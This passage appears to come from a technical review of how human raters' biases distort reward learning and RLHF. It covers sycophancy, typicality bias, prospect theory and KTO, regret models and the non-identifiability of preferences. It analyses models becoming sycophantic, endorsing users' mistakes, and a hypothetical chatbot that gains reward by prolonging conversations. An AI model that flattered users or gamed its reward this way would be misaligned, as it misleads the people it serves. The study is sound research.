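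When τ is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the condition becomes simpler: sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues translate this into a condition on raters' choices. For each pair made up of an agreeing and a correcting answer, take

log[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

and average it over such pairs, drawn according to the starting model's probabilities. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when this average is above zero.

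If the formula is only an approximation, the average must exceed a margin that depends on how poorly the formula fits. For example, if every true and fitted probability lies between 10% and 90%, and the fit has a mean error of 2 percentage points, the average must be above 0.22. An average of 0.22 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 55.5% of the time in every pair.

Winning most pairs does not guarantee that the average is positive. Suppose there is one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing answers. Raters choose each of nine agreeing answers over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. The average is

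0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

so very gentle training reduces sycophancy, even though most raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten.

Stronger training has the opposite effect in this example. The policy soon stops giving the absurd answer but keeps the other nine, and sycophancy rises once τ falls below about 10. If half of the starting model's answers agree, 57% agree at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high rewards can similarly reverse the direction. The condition on labels is therefore a guide to the first small step of training, and the exact condition, m₁ greater than m₀, is safer for predicting the rest.

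They tested the theory on factual questions with an added false suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Increasing the number of answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. These experiments measured bias in reward models and its effect on behaviour. They did not calculate the average log-odds from raters' labels, so the link from labels to reward depends on the researchers' proof.

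Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as participants in PRISM did. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### Familiar wording

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for a joke about cars five times and got the same joke each time. They attribute this loss of variety partly to typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour conventional, predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process.

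Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in labels using 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They used a base model, a language model not yet trained as an assistant, to measure how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each extra unit of average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) added 0.57 to the reward when measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

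The effect was moderate. When two answers differed by one standard deviation in predictability, the more predictable one was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely than the other to get the higher rating. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since a clear, well-organised answer can be both more predictable and more helpful than an equally correct one.

Zhang and colleagues checked four more datasets and found that the chosen answer was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Only two of the four are clear evidence about people, because GPT-4 labeled one of the others and the other was Skywork. This check also did not control for correctness.

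The effect on the policy follows from the formula derived above. If raters add α times the log-probability of a text to its latent utility, the reward is

r(a) = μ(a) + α log π₀(a)

and the policy becomes

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(1 + α/τ) × exp(μ(a)/τ)

Training therefore raises the starting model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. If several answers are equally good, μ is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities.

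Suppose a model knows five equally funny jokes about cars and α is 0.3.

| Joke | Starting model | Raters who prefer joke A to it | Policy at τ = 0.3 (power of 2) | Policy at τ = 0.1 (power of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | – | 61.5% | 88.3% |
| B | 20% | 55% | 15.4% | 5.5% |
| C | 20% | 55% | 15.4% | 5.5% |
| D | 10% | 60% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| E | 10% | 60% | 3.8% | 0.3% |

At most 60% of raters prefer the most familiar joke when it is compared with any one of the others, but at τ = 0.1 the policy produces it 88% of the time. The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 26% to 79%. Without typicality bias, each joke would be as likely as it was in the starting model.

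The measured 0.57 has to be divided by the text's length in tokens before it goes into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At τ = 0.1, that raises the starting probabilities to a power of only 1.03, far too weak to make the model repeat a single long text.

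Even so, the bias could strongly affect which kinds of text the model writes. Suppose half of the starting model's stories are conventional and half are unusual, and the conventional ones have an average log-probability 0.4 higher per token. (Pairs of stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment differed by about this much.) If the estimate of 0.57 also holds for stories, the conventional ones gain 0.23 in reward, and a rater chooses them over equally good unusual ones 56% of the time. At τ = 0.1, 91% of the policy's stories would be conventional. The stories would still differ in wording, but few would be surprising.

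### Other causes of lost variety

Much of the loss of variety happens before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of Tulu 3's poems at successive stages of the model's training. On a scale where 100% means completely dissimilar poems, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimization. About 70% of the drop came before the model had learned from any comparisons.

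Nik Khah and Bahreini found an even clearer split in how predictable stories were to a base model from a different family. After supervised fine-tuning, stories from the OLMo-2 models were 9.2% less surprising per token, and stories from the Zephyr models 24.9% less. Preference training slightly reversed the change, bringing the reductions to 7.0% and 24.0%. This is indirect evidence about variety, because more predictable stories are not necessarily more alike. They also tested whether training made the models favor predictable stories when acting as judges, and detected almost no change.

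Karouzos and colleagues found that some models lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference training. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), who cite this work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, attribute part of the problem to too little fine-tuning data. They compared four language models' answers to survey questions with those of human respondents. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human level.

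On programming tasks, some of Skobelev and colleagues' models initially gave more varied answers than people did, and fine-tuning reduced that variety towards the human level. A shortage of data can therefore make a model's answers either too varied or too uniform, whereas raters' preference for familiar wording can only make them more uniform.

Training a model to follow instructions may also damage its ability to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a choice among equally likely options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as the alternative. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning.

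Finally, RLHF can reduce variety even when raters have no bias. Suppose the starting model tells two jokes equally often, and one really is slightly funnier, so 57% of raters choose it, which gives a reward gap of 0.3. At τ = 0.05, the policy tells the funnier joke about 400 times as often as the other, although many people would enjoy hearing both.

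## Models of biased choice that replace the expected-utility maximiser

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about a tax return. Answer A is cautious, and she is sure it is worth 4 to her. Answer B recommends a bolder claim, and she values it at 10 if the advice is right and −w if it is wrong. She thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, and she picks A.

If she maximises expected utility, she picked A because 4 is more than (10 − w)/2, so w must be above 2. If she counts losses double, she picked A because 4 is more than (10 − 2w)/2, so w need only be above 1. If w is actually 1.5, the rater who counts losses double picks A, and a learner that assumes she maximises expected utility concludes that w is above 2. The learner overestimates the harm of bad advice because it attributes all her caution to that harm.

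To avoid this mistake, the learner needs a more accurate planner, which is the rule that turns a rater's values into choices. Most proposals keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the score r(a) with V(a), the value a biased rater attaches to answer a. This value can differ from the answer's expected utility. The formulas for V come mostly from psychology and economics.

### Losses and odds

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory is the best-known alternative to expected utility. It measures each outcome x from a reference point, such as what the person already has or expects, and values it as

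v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^α for losses

An α below 1 means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 means that losses weigh more than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman found median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 in experiments with gambles for money.

The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight,

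W(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

which is larger than p for rare events and smaller than p for likely ones. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of g were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss counts as 4% and a 50% chance counts as 45%.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models an optimist, who distorts the odds in another way, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by e^(ω × value) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Each of these planners implies a different interpretation of the same choice between the two tax answers when the reference point is 0.

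| How the rater evaluates answer B | What her choice of A reveals |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | w is above 2 |
| Losses count double | w is above 1 |
| Prospect theory's values, true probabilities | w is above 0.31 |
| Prospect theory's values and weights | nothing, since she picks A even if w is 0 |
| Optimism, with ω = 0.02 | w is between 3.9 and about 150 |

The optimism in the last row is mild. When w is 3.9, it raises the optimist's probability of good advice from 50% to 57%. The upper limit is a quirk of the formula. If the bad outcome is terrible enough, the optimist hardly believes in it and picks B again. The standard model overstates the harm when people are loss-averse and understates it when they are optimistic, so a learner can't apply one general discount for human irrationality.

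Chan and colleagues use a similar formula to model the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over random events. It raises every probability to a power n, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With n = 2, a 60% chance feels like 69%, and with n = 5 it feels like 88%. The formula would not change the tax example, because its two outcomes are equally likely.

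The reference point can matter as much as any of these numbers. A rater who expects an answer worth 4 sees A as neutral and B as either a gain of 6 or a loss of 4 + w. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she picks A even when w is 0. Her expectations may depend on the last few answers she read, and preference datasets rarely record those.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how the wrong planner affects a learner, using a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot has seven possible actions, and the same action can end differently because the pedestrians move partly at random. The researchers simulated each action 50 times per scene and recorded five features, including collisions and progress towards the goal. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions.

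When these users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed prospect theory chose better actions than one that assumed expected utility, and more data did not close the gap. When the users maximised expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

Both results are unsurprising because the better learner in each case assumed the formula that had generated the choices. No people took part, and the score used the simulated user's own choice as its standard, so a learner could do well by reproducing her excessive caution along with her values. Applying the method to text would be harder, because the odds that a piece of advice is right are the rater's own estimate, which the learner can't see.

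### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The best-known use of prospect theory in language models is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed it to train a policy on single answers labelled good or bad, without paired comparisons or a separate reward model.

Write x for log[π(a)/π₀(a)], which measures how much more likely answer a has become since training began. The reference point x₀ is the policy's overall drift from its starting model, measured as a KL divergence. KTO then gives the answer a value of

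λ_D × σ(η(x − x₀)) if its label is good, or λ_U × σ(η(x₀ − x)) if its label is bad

and training raises the average value. The constant η sets how quickly the value levels off. Using x in place of a reward makes some sense, because after ideal RLHF training an answer's reward equals τx plus a constant for the prompt.

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and the general shape of its curve, but uses a logistic function because the original power function made training numerically unstable. It drops probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of a model's possible outputs. Loss aversion is optional and off by default (λ_D = λ_U = 1). Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to give good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, whereas the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains.

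These settings were chosen for their test scores, not for how well they predict raters' choices. In one experiment, halving the weight of good examples cut a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling the weight cut it to 45.3. Neither result is evidence about people's attitudes to losses.

KTO can nevertheless work well. In the same experiment, it scored 53.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0 for direct preference optimization. But the labels in the training data came from GPT-4, so human loss aversion is an unlikely explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO may do better because it largely ignores examples whose x is very far from the reference point, some of which may be mislabelled. That would protect against random labelling errors, but not against a bias that raters share.

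KTO also applies prospect theory in the opposite direction from the tax example, where a learner uses the rater's known bias to infer w. KTO treats the value function as a description of what satisfies people and trains the policy to maximise it, so any bias in that function becomes part of the goal. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such losses "human-aware", but they say they chose the term by analogy with "hardware-aware" and do not claim that a simple loss function fully captures human behaviour.

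Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, restored the missing probability weights. Their method limits how much each token can influence training once its probability has changed by a certain amount. They could not practically measure how people perceive the odds of a model's outputs, so they assumed that people's perception of these odds is distorted in the same shape as in choices about money.

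On instruction-following, models trained this way on existing answers matched models trained on fresh answers from the policy, and training ran up to six times faster. On mathematics problems, the method let developers generate new training data up to 64 times less often without loss of performance. Because software checks the answers to those problems and no rater's perception is involved, at least some of the benefit probably comes from steadier training.

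### Impatience

Some answers pay off later than others. A student might choose between a solution to her homework problem, worth 6 to her now, and a lesson worth 10 in a week. Standard models of planning multiply a reward by the same discount factor, γ, for each week of delay. With γ = 0.5, the lesson is worth 5 to her now, so she takes the solution.

Under hyperbolic discounting, she divides a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in weeks. With k = 1, the lesson is again worth 5, and she takes the solution. If she instead chooses now between getting the solution in five weeks and the lesson in six, their values are 6/6 = 1.0 and 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so she prefers the lesson. With a constant discount factor, she would prefer the solution both times, because five extra weeks would shrink both values in the same proportion.

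A rater who judges answers as she reads them is like a student choosing between a solution and a lesson for today. She prefers the solution now, although she would choose the lesson for next month. A reward model with no term for delay will score the solution above the lesson, as if she cared little about learning.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

In robotics and games, raters often compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip to get its partial return, then puts the two partial returns into the logistic formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate a problem with this model using two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only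 the scrape incurs a penalty within its clip, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the amount of reward that the behaviour throws away:

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from situation s onwards. Suppose a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100. The car heading for the wall starts at 0 and ends at −100, which gives a regret of 100. The car that escapes starts at −5, because a scrape is the best available result, then loses 5 and ends at 0, which gives a regret of 0. The model predicts that raters will prefer the clip with less regret.

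That formula applies when each action has only one possible result. When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues compare the expected result of each action with that of the best action, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Preferring the car that escapes is rational. The partial-return model misinterprets this preference because it assumes the rater is answering a different question from the one she has in mind.

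Knox and colleagues collected people's choices between clips of a simple grid-world game. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, and learning with the regret model led to behaviour that better served people's goals. They also proved that unlimited data from raters who judge by regret would identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. The partial-return model lacks this guarantee in some settings, such as when each clip lasts only one step. However, the regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which raters with little expertise are less likely to do.

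*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters judge a partial answer by imagining how it will continue. They may prefer a passage that has earned no reward so far if they expect it to continue well, but not if they expect it to continue badly. The imagined continuation is then part of the hidden context.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters judge by regret, the score developers fit with the partial-return formula estimates an action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm, because the highest possible total is then 0 and the only way to reach it is to take a best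 action every time.

Choices between clips of equal length depend only on differences between scores, so the data do not fix the zero point, and errors in estimating it can do harm. Suppose a reward model scores the best reply at every turn of a conversation as +0.2 instead of 0. A chatbot trained to maximise the total over the conversation then gains 0.2 from each extra turn, so it does best by never letting the conversation end. If the error is −0.2, it does best by ending the conversation as soon as it can.

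Knox and colleagues found this pattern in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared treating the learned score as a reward to add up with taking the action that had the highest score. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether the best behaviour would end the task and whether going round in a circle earned a positive total.

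RLHF for chatbots mostly avoids this problem because it treats each reply as a separate task. Treating replies separately is hard to justify on the usual interpretation because it ignores the rest of the conversation. But if raters judge by regret, their choices already take later turns into account, and choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes a different approach, which is to get raters to judge in the way the learner assumes.

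### Answers that resemble one another

The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options gives each option a weight of e^(reward) and counts near-copies as separate options. If a left-hand and a right-hand route are equally good, adding two near-copies of the right-hand route cuts the predicted probability of going left from 50% to 25%.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options:

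P(a) ∝ e^(r(a)) / Σ s(a,c)

where s(a,c) measures how similar a and c are, and the sum includes a itself. The three routes on the right then share the probability of a single route, and the probability of going left stays at 50%.

In a test of the formula on 77 people, one group chose between a left and a right route of equal length around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% went left. The standard model predicts 23% for the second group, and the corrected model predicts 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to just over a half. The result is evidence against the standard prediction, but the extra routes may still have had some effect.

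The correction has no effect when a rater compares just two answers, because similarity is symmetric and the formula therefore divides both weights by the same number. It could matter when raters rank four answers at once, or when people write example answers for a model to imitate, since a writer in effect chooses among all the texts she could have written.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

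Chan and colleagues compared many of these biases within a single framework. Their work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a person's rewards from her actions in a task. They began with the Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of situation s is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation, s′, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action. Each bias comes from changing one part of the equation.

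| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Softer maximum, set by β | Random error |
| Probabilities P | Powers of P, or extra weight on good outcomes | Illusion of control, optimism |
| Reward r | Logarithm of its size, with losses multiplied by c | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Larger value in place of the sum | Caring about the best moment, not the total |
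| Discount factor γ | Lower γ, a short horizon or hyperbolic discounting | Impatience |

The main experiment used 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried a reward, each of which could be one of four sizes, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a known bias and a known reward function acted for up to 30 steps, and a learner used Bayes' rule to update its probability for each candidate. The learner's score was −log of the probability it gave the true reward function, so lower was better. A learner that ignores the evidence gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16.

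When the learner wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour, because the wrong model can make a learner confident in the wrong answer. For example, if the model lowers the true candidate's probability from 1/64 to 1/1,000, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.91.

For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. A noisily rational person would be likely to do this only if the nearby reward were almost as large, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that it is. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even when it got the strength of the bias wrong.

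With the correct model, the learner could infer more about the reward from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true of every bias except loss aversion, for at least one strength of the bias. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by the opposite of an illusion of control, in which the person acts as if the results of her actions were almost random.

In the tax example, suppose the learner knows that w is either 0.5 or 1.5. An expected-utility maximiser picks B in both cases, so her choice reveals nothing about w. A rater who counts losses double picks B if w is 0.5 and A if w is 1.5, so a learner that knows about her bias can work out w from her choice.

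Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information,

I = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity is zero when every candidate reward would lead to the same behaviour, and largest when each leads to different behaviour. Planners that earn as much reward as possible may therefore reveal very little about it.

One proof that irrational choices can reveal more about a reward than rational ones uses a choice between an action worth 0 and an action worth a positive whole number. A rational person always takes the valuable action, so a learner can't infer the number from her choices. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so a learner that observes enough choices can work out the number. Reward learners that use the Bradley–Terry model infer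 the strength of preferences from inconsistency in the same way.

A driving simulation gave similar results. The learner had to infer which of four weights a driver put on speed, and a learner that ignored the evidence would score 1.39 (lower is better). A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way whatever the weight, and the learner scored 1.38. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The learner then scored 0.69, the same as if it had narrowed the four candidates down to two.

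People who are still learning a task pose a related problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify her preferred action in each situation from that alone, but generally cannot tell how she ranks the other actions. The paper obtains stronger guarantees for people who learn to act Boltzmann-rationally, because they keep trying worse actions at rates that depend on how bad those actions are.

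A bias helps reward inference only if it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. If w is either 1.5 or 2.5, the expected-utility maximiser's choice reveals which, while the rater who counts losses double picks A in both cases. Chan and colleagues compared rationality with each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse.

These experiments used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and that nobody has independent access to a person's true reward function to check the learner's answer against. A learner would need a precise model of a rater's bias to gain the advantage the paper describes, and no such model exists for people who compare chatbot answers.

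### How wrong the model of the person can be

Any model of human choice will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. For any dataset in a task with continuous actions, and any margin of error, they could construct a hypothetical person who fits the learner's model within that margin but whose behaviour leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. This person is biased at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to be true of a real person.

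They also proved a more encouraging result, which applies if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that becomes less popular as some reward grows must not become popular again as it grows further. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model

where c measures how strongly the log-probability curves. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error.

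Hong and colleagues derived upper bounds on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 chooses among five actions with rewards of up to 1, and the learner assumes a factor of 0.99. Their formula gives an upper bound of 800, although even a learner that assumed she acted completely at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

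In simulations by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that modelled them as experts could infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then changed the learner's model in steps from expert play towards the imitation. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the model improved.

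Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions can be very close and still rank every option in the opposite order. For example, one reward function might score answer A 0.01 above answer B, while another scores B 0.01 above A. The reward gap differs by only 0.02, but the ranking is reversed. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a small error in the reward when the error in behaviour is small. In the example, Boltzmann-rational raters with β = 1 pick A 50.25% of the time under the first reward function and 49.75% under the second, so an error of half a percentage point in behaviour is enough to reverse the ranking.

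Even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can do as much damage. A person's behaviour stays the same if γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number to each situation. After discounting, the amount added when she enters a situation cancels the amount subtracted when she leaves it. The learner therefore can't rule out such an addition from her behaviour. If the learner assumes γ = 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, the addition no longer cancels, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) remains. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about where her actions lead.

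An error in β does no such harm, because it rescales the rewards without changing their order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds of error, while the perfectly rational model tolerates none. If a learner has to assume something wrong about a person, noisy rationality is usually a safer assumption than perfect rationality.

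These theorems describe worst cases over very broad classes of reward functions. Excluding enormous values of Φ, for example by penalising large rewards, would rule out the most extreme cases. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might weaken their results, as long as the restrictions don't exclude the true reward. The discount factor plays no part when a reward model scores single replies, so errors about it matter mainly when developers want a reward function for multi-step tasks.

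## Whether choices alone can separate bias from preference

A learner can correct for a rater's bias if the bias is known, and Chan and colleagues showed that a known bias can even make the rater's choices more informative. But developers rarely know the bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no number of choices is enough on its own to infer both the bias and the reward. The learner also needs an assumption about which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about what that assumption should be.

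### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. The planner takes R as input and outputs her behaviour, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. A pair fits if p(R) equals her actual behaviour.

A learner could know everything a person would do, even in situations she will never face, and still be unable to rule out any reward function. We can define a planner that outputs her actual behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Paired with any reward function, even one that values only how many times an answer uses the letter Q, this planner fits her behaviour perfectly.

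When bias cannot be separated from preference, a rater's choices do not determine which of two answers the rater values more. This is more serious than other gaps in reward learning. Choices also do not determine the zero point of the scores, but this does not affect which answer is better. Nor can average utility always be recovered from choices, because they do not measure how strongly people feel.

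In the earlier example, 62% of raters pick an overvalued confident answer over a better careful one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the learner can infer from this figure only that latent utility and bias together favour the confident answer by 0.5. The confident answer could be worse by 1 with a bias of 1.5 in its favour, as in the example, or better by 10 with a bias of 9.5 against it. A standard reward model assumes that the bias is zero and concludes that the confident answer is better by 0.5.

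A system that acts on the wrong reward can do great harm. Suppose it must choose between two answers, each worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible shortfall is 2, which occurs when it picks an answer worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it picks each answer half the time, it averages 0 in that case and falls short by 1. Favouring either answer makes the worst case worse, because the favoured answer may be the one worth −1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result, due to Everitt and colleagues, to show that whatever the system does, some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out leaves it with at least half the largest possible shortfall.

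### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A planner that ignores a passion for the letter Q looks needlessly elaborate, so preferring simplicity might seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

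The four pairs below fit the behaviour of a rater who always picks the more confident of two answers. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate, and many people would find the last one the most sensible.

| Planner | Reward function | What a system trained on that reward would write |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the answer with the highest reward | 1 for the answer she picks, 0 for the other | Very confident answers |
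| Reversed: takes the answer with the lowest reward | −1 for the answer she picks, 0 for the other | Very hesitant answers |
| Indifferent: takes the more confident answer whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Mistaken: believes confident answers are more accurate, and takes the one that seems more accurate | Accuracy | Accurate answers |

All four predict exactly the same clicks, so a test on held-out labels cannot choose between them.

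The simplicity argument compares the length of each pair's program with the length of the shortest program for the rater's behaviour. Suppose the shortest program for the behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be turned into a program for it by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function, which might take another 10 bits. The pair's program must therefore be at least 990 bits long, because otherwise the lengthened program would produce the behaviour in fewer than 1,000 bits.

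Building the degenerate pairs from the behaviour takes almost as little code. The made-up reward function, for example, only has to check whether an answer is the one she would pick. If the added code takes 10 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,010 bits, within 20 bits of the shortest any pair could be.

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol and everything else is very long, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages in which these conversions are short.

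Even a degenerate pair close to the minimum could be less probable than a sensible one. If a learner halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, a degenerate pair 20 bits above the minimum would be about a million times less probable than a sensible pair right at it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is far from the minimum, but they label this a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible pair must include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify the size of that effect for chocolate and for wine, and for each person.

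They add that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and that some people change their minds about which choice in a gambling problem is rational. Behaviour alone doesn't settle which choices are rational, so a sensible pair has to contain extra information. This seems plausible, though nobody has measured the complexity of a human planner.

Simplicity helps even less in distinguishing a reward function from its opposite. If we start with any sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs.

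Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Asking for a simple reward function doesn't help either, because a reward of 0 for everything is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still meet that requirement by treating the rater as greedy on some prompts and indifferent on the rest, in whatever proportion makes the two equally complex.

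### What people assume about one another

Suppose someone points out a factual mistake in the confident answer, and the rater switches to the careful one. Most people would take this as good evidence that she wanted accuracy all along. The greedy explanation also fits the new click if the reward is 1 for confident answers in which nobody has pointed out a mistake. People reject that explanation because they assume that correcting a false belief brings someone's choices closer to what she wants.

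Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption. It concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and a learner cannot get it from observation alone. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, since people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning about bias if the learner starts with some of these assumptions.

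Examining how a person's brain reaches a choice might provide another kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are opposites, but both explain the call. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether she was working out the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would still have to know which signals in her brain represented the cards.

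### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how little a learner can assume and still succeed. They used simulated agents that moved around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly. Of five others, two were impatient in different ways, one was short-sighted, one overestimated the risk of slipping, and one underestimated it. Noisy versions of all six brought the total to twelve.

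A neural network served as the planner. It predicted the agent's moves from a map and a set of rewards. Training could adjust the network, the guessed rewards or both until its predictions matched what the agent had done.

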